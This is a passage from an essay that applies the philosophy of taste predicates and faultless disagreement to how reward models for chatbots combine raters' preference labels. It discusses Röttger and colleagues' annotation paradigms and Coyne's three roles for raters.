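Lasersohn rejects the idea that "fun" means fun for at least one person. Mary can hate roller coasters and sincerely say "This is not fun" while knowing that other people enjoy them. A developer who ranked answers by the high end of their ranges would use a similarly weak standard, since an answer could come first because a few people loved it. Ranking by the low end, the safeguard Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested, is closer to testing whether nearly everyone finds the answer acceptable.

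Capraru's *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste* defends a contextualist account inspired by supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. In its usual form, supervaluationism counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If judges took the place of these ways of making a sentence precise, "A is better than B" would be neither true nor false whenever the judges disagreed. A distributional model can also distinguish a 60–40 split from a 95–5 split.

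However, the distributional models described earlier do not quantify over judges in the way that "A is tastier than B" requires. The relevant quantity is

share of judges j for whom T_j(A) > T_j(B)

but these models draw the two values independently, which amounts to calculating

share of pairs of judges (j, k) for whom T_j(A) > T_k(B)

Suppose John's degrees of tastiness are 3 for the soup and 2 for the stew, and Mary's are 1 and 0. Both prefer the soup, so the share of raters who prefer it is 100 per cent. If each dish's degree is instead drawn independently from the two raters, the soup scores higher only 75 per cent of the time, because the soup by Mary's taste (1) falls below the stew by John's (2). Training a model that compares independent draws on these unanimous votes would push the ranges for the two dishes apart until its prediction approached 100 per cent. The ranges would then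 no longer show that John likes the stew more than Mary likes the soup.

### "Better" without "good"

"Tastier than" requires only a measure function, but "tasty" also requires a threshold, and comparisons provide no information about where it lies. Suppose someone asks about a medicine and both candidate answers are dangerous, but raters agree that one is less so. The less dangerous answer gets a higher score, just as the better of two excellent answers would if the votes were the same. Because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, no score marks where answers become good. A developer can use the scores to find the best of ten answers, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

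The lack of a threshold is also an advantage, because differing thresholds do not explain disagreement in comparisons. In Silk's example, the dispute over whether a birthday cake is good enough could not affect a choice between two cakes. Differing thresholds can explain disagreement in yes-or-no labels, and in ratings by people who use the scale differently. Fang and colleagues' anchor method can establish thresholds by asking raters whether an answer is "acceptable" or "good", but using the same thresholds for everyone assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "good".

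### No common scale across raters

People sometimes compare tastiness across tasters. Silk imagines a company that makes both dog food and cat food. "The dog food is tastier than the cat food" can mean that dogs find the dog food tastier than cats find the cat food. To represent this, Silk uses a single measure function that accounts for which animals the food is for. People can still argue over which function to use, for example if one thinks that only the tastes of refined animals should count.

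Comparisons by individual raters do not provide such a function, even when all the raters share a set of features. In the earlier example with concision and warmth, answer A scored 1.9 for the first rater and 0.85 for the second. The zero point of each feature is arbitrary, so a developer could subtract 1 from the concision of every answer. A's scores would become −0.1 and 0.35. The gap between A and B would stay the same for each rater, and so would every predicted choice, but the first rater, who had seemed to like A more than the second did, would now seem to like it less.

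*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences are often incomparable across value systems. Any rule that compares how satisfied different people are, such as max-min aggregation, therefore needs a common scale that the preferences themselves don't provide, and choosing that scale is partly an ethical decision.

### Taste and error in the same label

Lasersohn holds that people have a special authority over their own enjoyment. That authority extends to a rater vector only if the rater's labels report her taste. Suppose Mary chooses a confident answer over a hesitant one without noticing that the confident answer gives the wrong date. She has authority over whether she likes confident prose, but not over whether the date is right. Training uses her choice like any other label, so her vector may represent her as preferring confidence to accuracy.

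*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind standard training: each person has a preference, the labelling task captures it, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Rater-conditioned models avoid the last assumption but still depend on the other two. They may even depend on them more, because other people's choices can offset a mistake by Mary in a pooled model, while her own vector may be based on only a few comparisons. Lambert notes that a score also reflects the rating interface and how the developer framed the comparison.

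Both fields have terms that allow for people to differ without anyone being wrong. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid answers. It notes that one researcher prefers "human label variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" could imply that somebody is wrong. Philosophers call a disagreement "faultless" when nobody is wrong. A reward model cannot distinguish conflicting labels that involve a mistake from those that don't.

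### Judging for oneself or for someone else

A comparison normally records the prompt, the answers, the choice and sometimes the rater, but not whether the rater judged from her own standpoint (autocentric, in Lasersohn's terms) or from someone else's (exocentric).

Suppose a nurse wants exact doses when she asks about medicines, but as a paid rater she imagines a worried patient and chooses answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Her vector will then represent a preference for caution, and a chatbot that uses it will give her the kind of answers she chose for the patient. The network can learn to adapt to the person asking if the prompt makes clear who that is, but here the nurse only imagined the patient.

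Clear instructions can reduce this ambiguity. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In the *descriptive* paradigm, annotators give their own views, so that researchers can study or model the differences. In the *prescriptive* paradigm, annotators all apply one view, which the developer sets out in guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

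To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
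| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The descriptive group's kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement, so the group's 73.9 per cent is only about 7 points above chance.

The control group's low agreement shows that asking people to apply "the criteria" has little effect if the criteria are vague. Röttger and colleagues infer that these annotators fell back on their own views, because the posts they disagreed on did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group. They may instead have tried to apply the short definition but interpreted it in different ways. The experiment also cannot show whether guidelines changed anyone's view of how hostile a post was. "Hateful", like "tasty", needs a threshold, and detailed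 guidelines can produce agreement by setting one.

With prescriptive labels, the guidelines are the single judge. Disagreement means someone misapplied them or they are unclear, so a pooled score makes sense once the developer has corrected the problem. With descriptive labels, each rater is a separate judge, which suits a distributional or rater-conditioned model. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement in descriptive labels may still come from error, and they warn that representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or hundreds of people. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

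Even prescriptive data sets usually omit the reason for a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom record which guideline they applied, and proposes that they do so. Developers could similarly record the standpoint from which a rater judged. They could ask "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer would suit the person who wrote this prompt?" separately, and store the question with each choice.

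Neither paradigm determines whose taste should count when people use the chatbot. The user's own taste is a natural choice for an answer that only she will read. If she asks for a birthday poem for her grandmother, her grandmother's taste matters more, so giving the reward model the user's vector would be a mistake, however accurately it represented the user.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons why developers should follow raters' judgements. Each reason assigns raters a different role.

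In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, favoured applicants who agreed with them, and used a chat room to answer contractors' questions about difficult cases. Designers who think such a rater is wrong have no reason to defer to her.

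In the *evidence* role, a rater's judgement gives designers a reason to believe something about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project here because its researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement.

In the *authority* role, raters' choices give designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must normally have agreed to be guided by them. He gives jury learning as an example, because it makes the developer choose whose votes will count.

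The last column of the table extends Coyne's argument to the different kinds of reward model.

| Role | What disagreement means | How to combine labels | Suitable reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Noise around the designers' view | Usually by majority | Pooled |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are mistaken | Usually by majority | Pooled |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | The variety that the developer wants to measure | By the share of raters on each side | Distributional |
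| Authority | A conflict that needs a fair decision | By a rule that needs moral justification | Depends on the rule |

Majority voting suits factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If five raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks if they share a blind spot. In matters of taste, a larger majority doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

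Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point for the authority role, although he notes that philosophers dispute it. An ordinary pooled model does not reliably follow this rule, as the five-rater example shows. A developer who claims to let raters decide therefore has to justify the voting rule as well as the choice of raters.

Coyne argues that developers often mix these roles in ways that defeat their purpose. If raters are supposed to represent the public, for instance, removing those who disagree with the designers makes the group less representative. Vague instructions are a related problem. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Coyne suggests such instructions may partly explain the low agreement among raters in many projects. The control group's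 results in Röttger and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, although those annotators judged hate speech, not chatbot answers.

Coyne chooses a role by asking what would make an answer to the rater's question correct. He recommends treating raters' judgments as evidence about facts when they check a medication dose, as evidence about community standards when they judge offensiveness, and as authoritative when they decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies. He also recommends collecting separate labels for different qualities. Mary's missed date could then count as an error in the accuracy data without affecting what the developer learns about her taste in prose.

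Separate scores still have to be combined, and Coyne leaves open how to weight them. The weights cannot be determined from comparisons alone, because Bradley-Terry scores for accuracy and style reflect how consistently raters chose, not how much each quality matters.

For style, Coyne favours extension, sometimes combined with evidence about what customers like. He argues that no tone is objectively correct and that developers have a right to decide how their product sounds. That right would allow a developer to give everyone the same tone, but it does not follow that a single tone would serve users best. Style is also the quality most like tastiness, so a personal score makes most sense there.

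A user who compares answers to personalise her own chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of the three roles. She doesn't stand in for the designers or need to represent anyone else. Her choices are evidence of her own preferences, and she has a strong claim to decide about answers that only she will read. A rater-conditioned model suits this case best because it learns the taste of the person whose taste should count.
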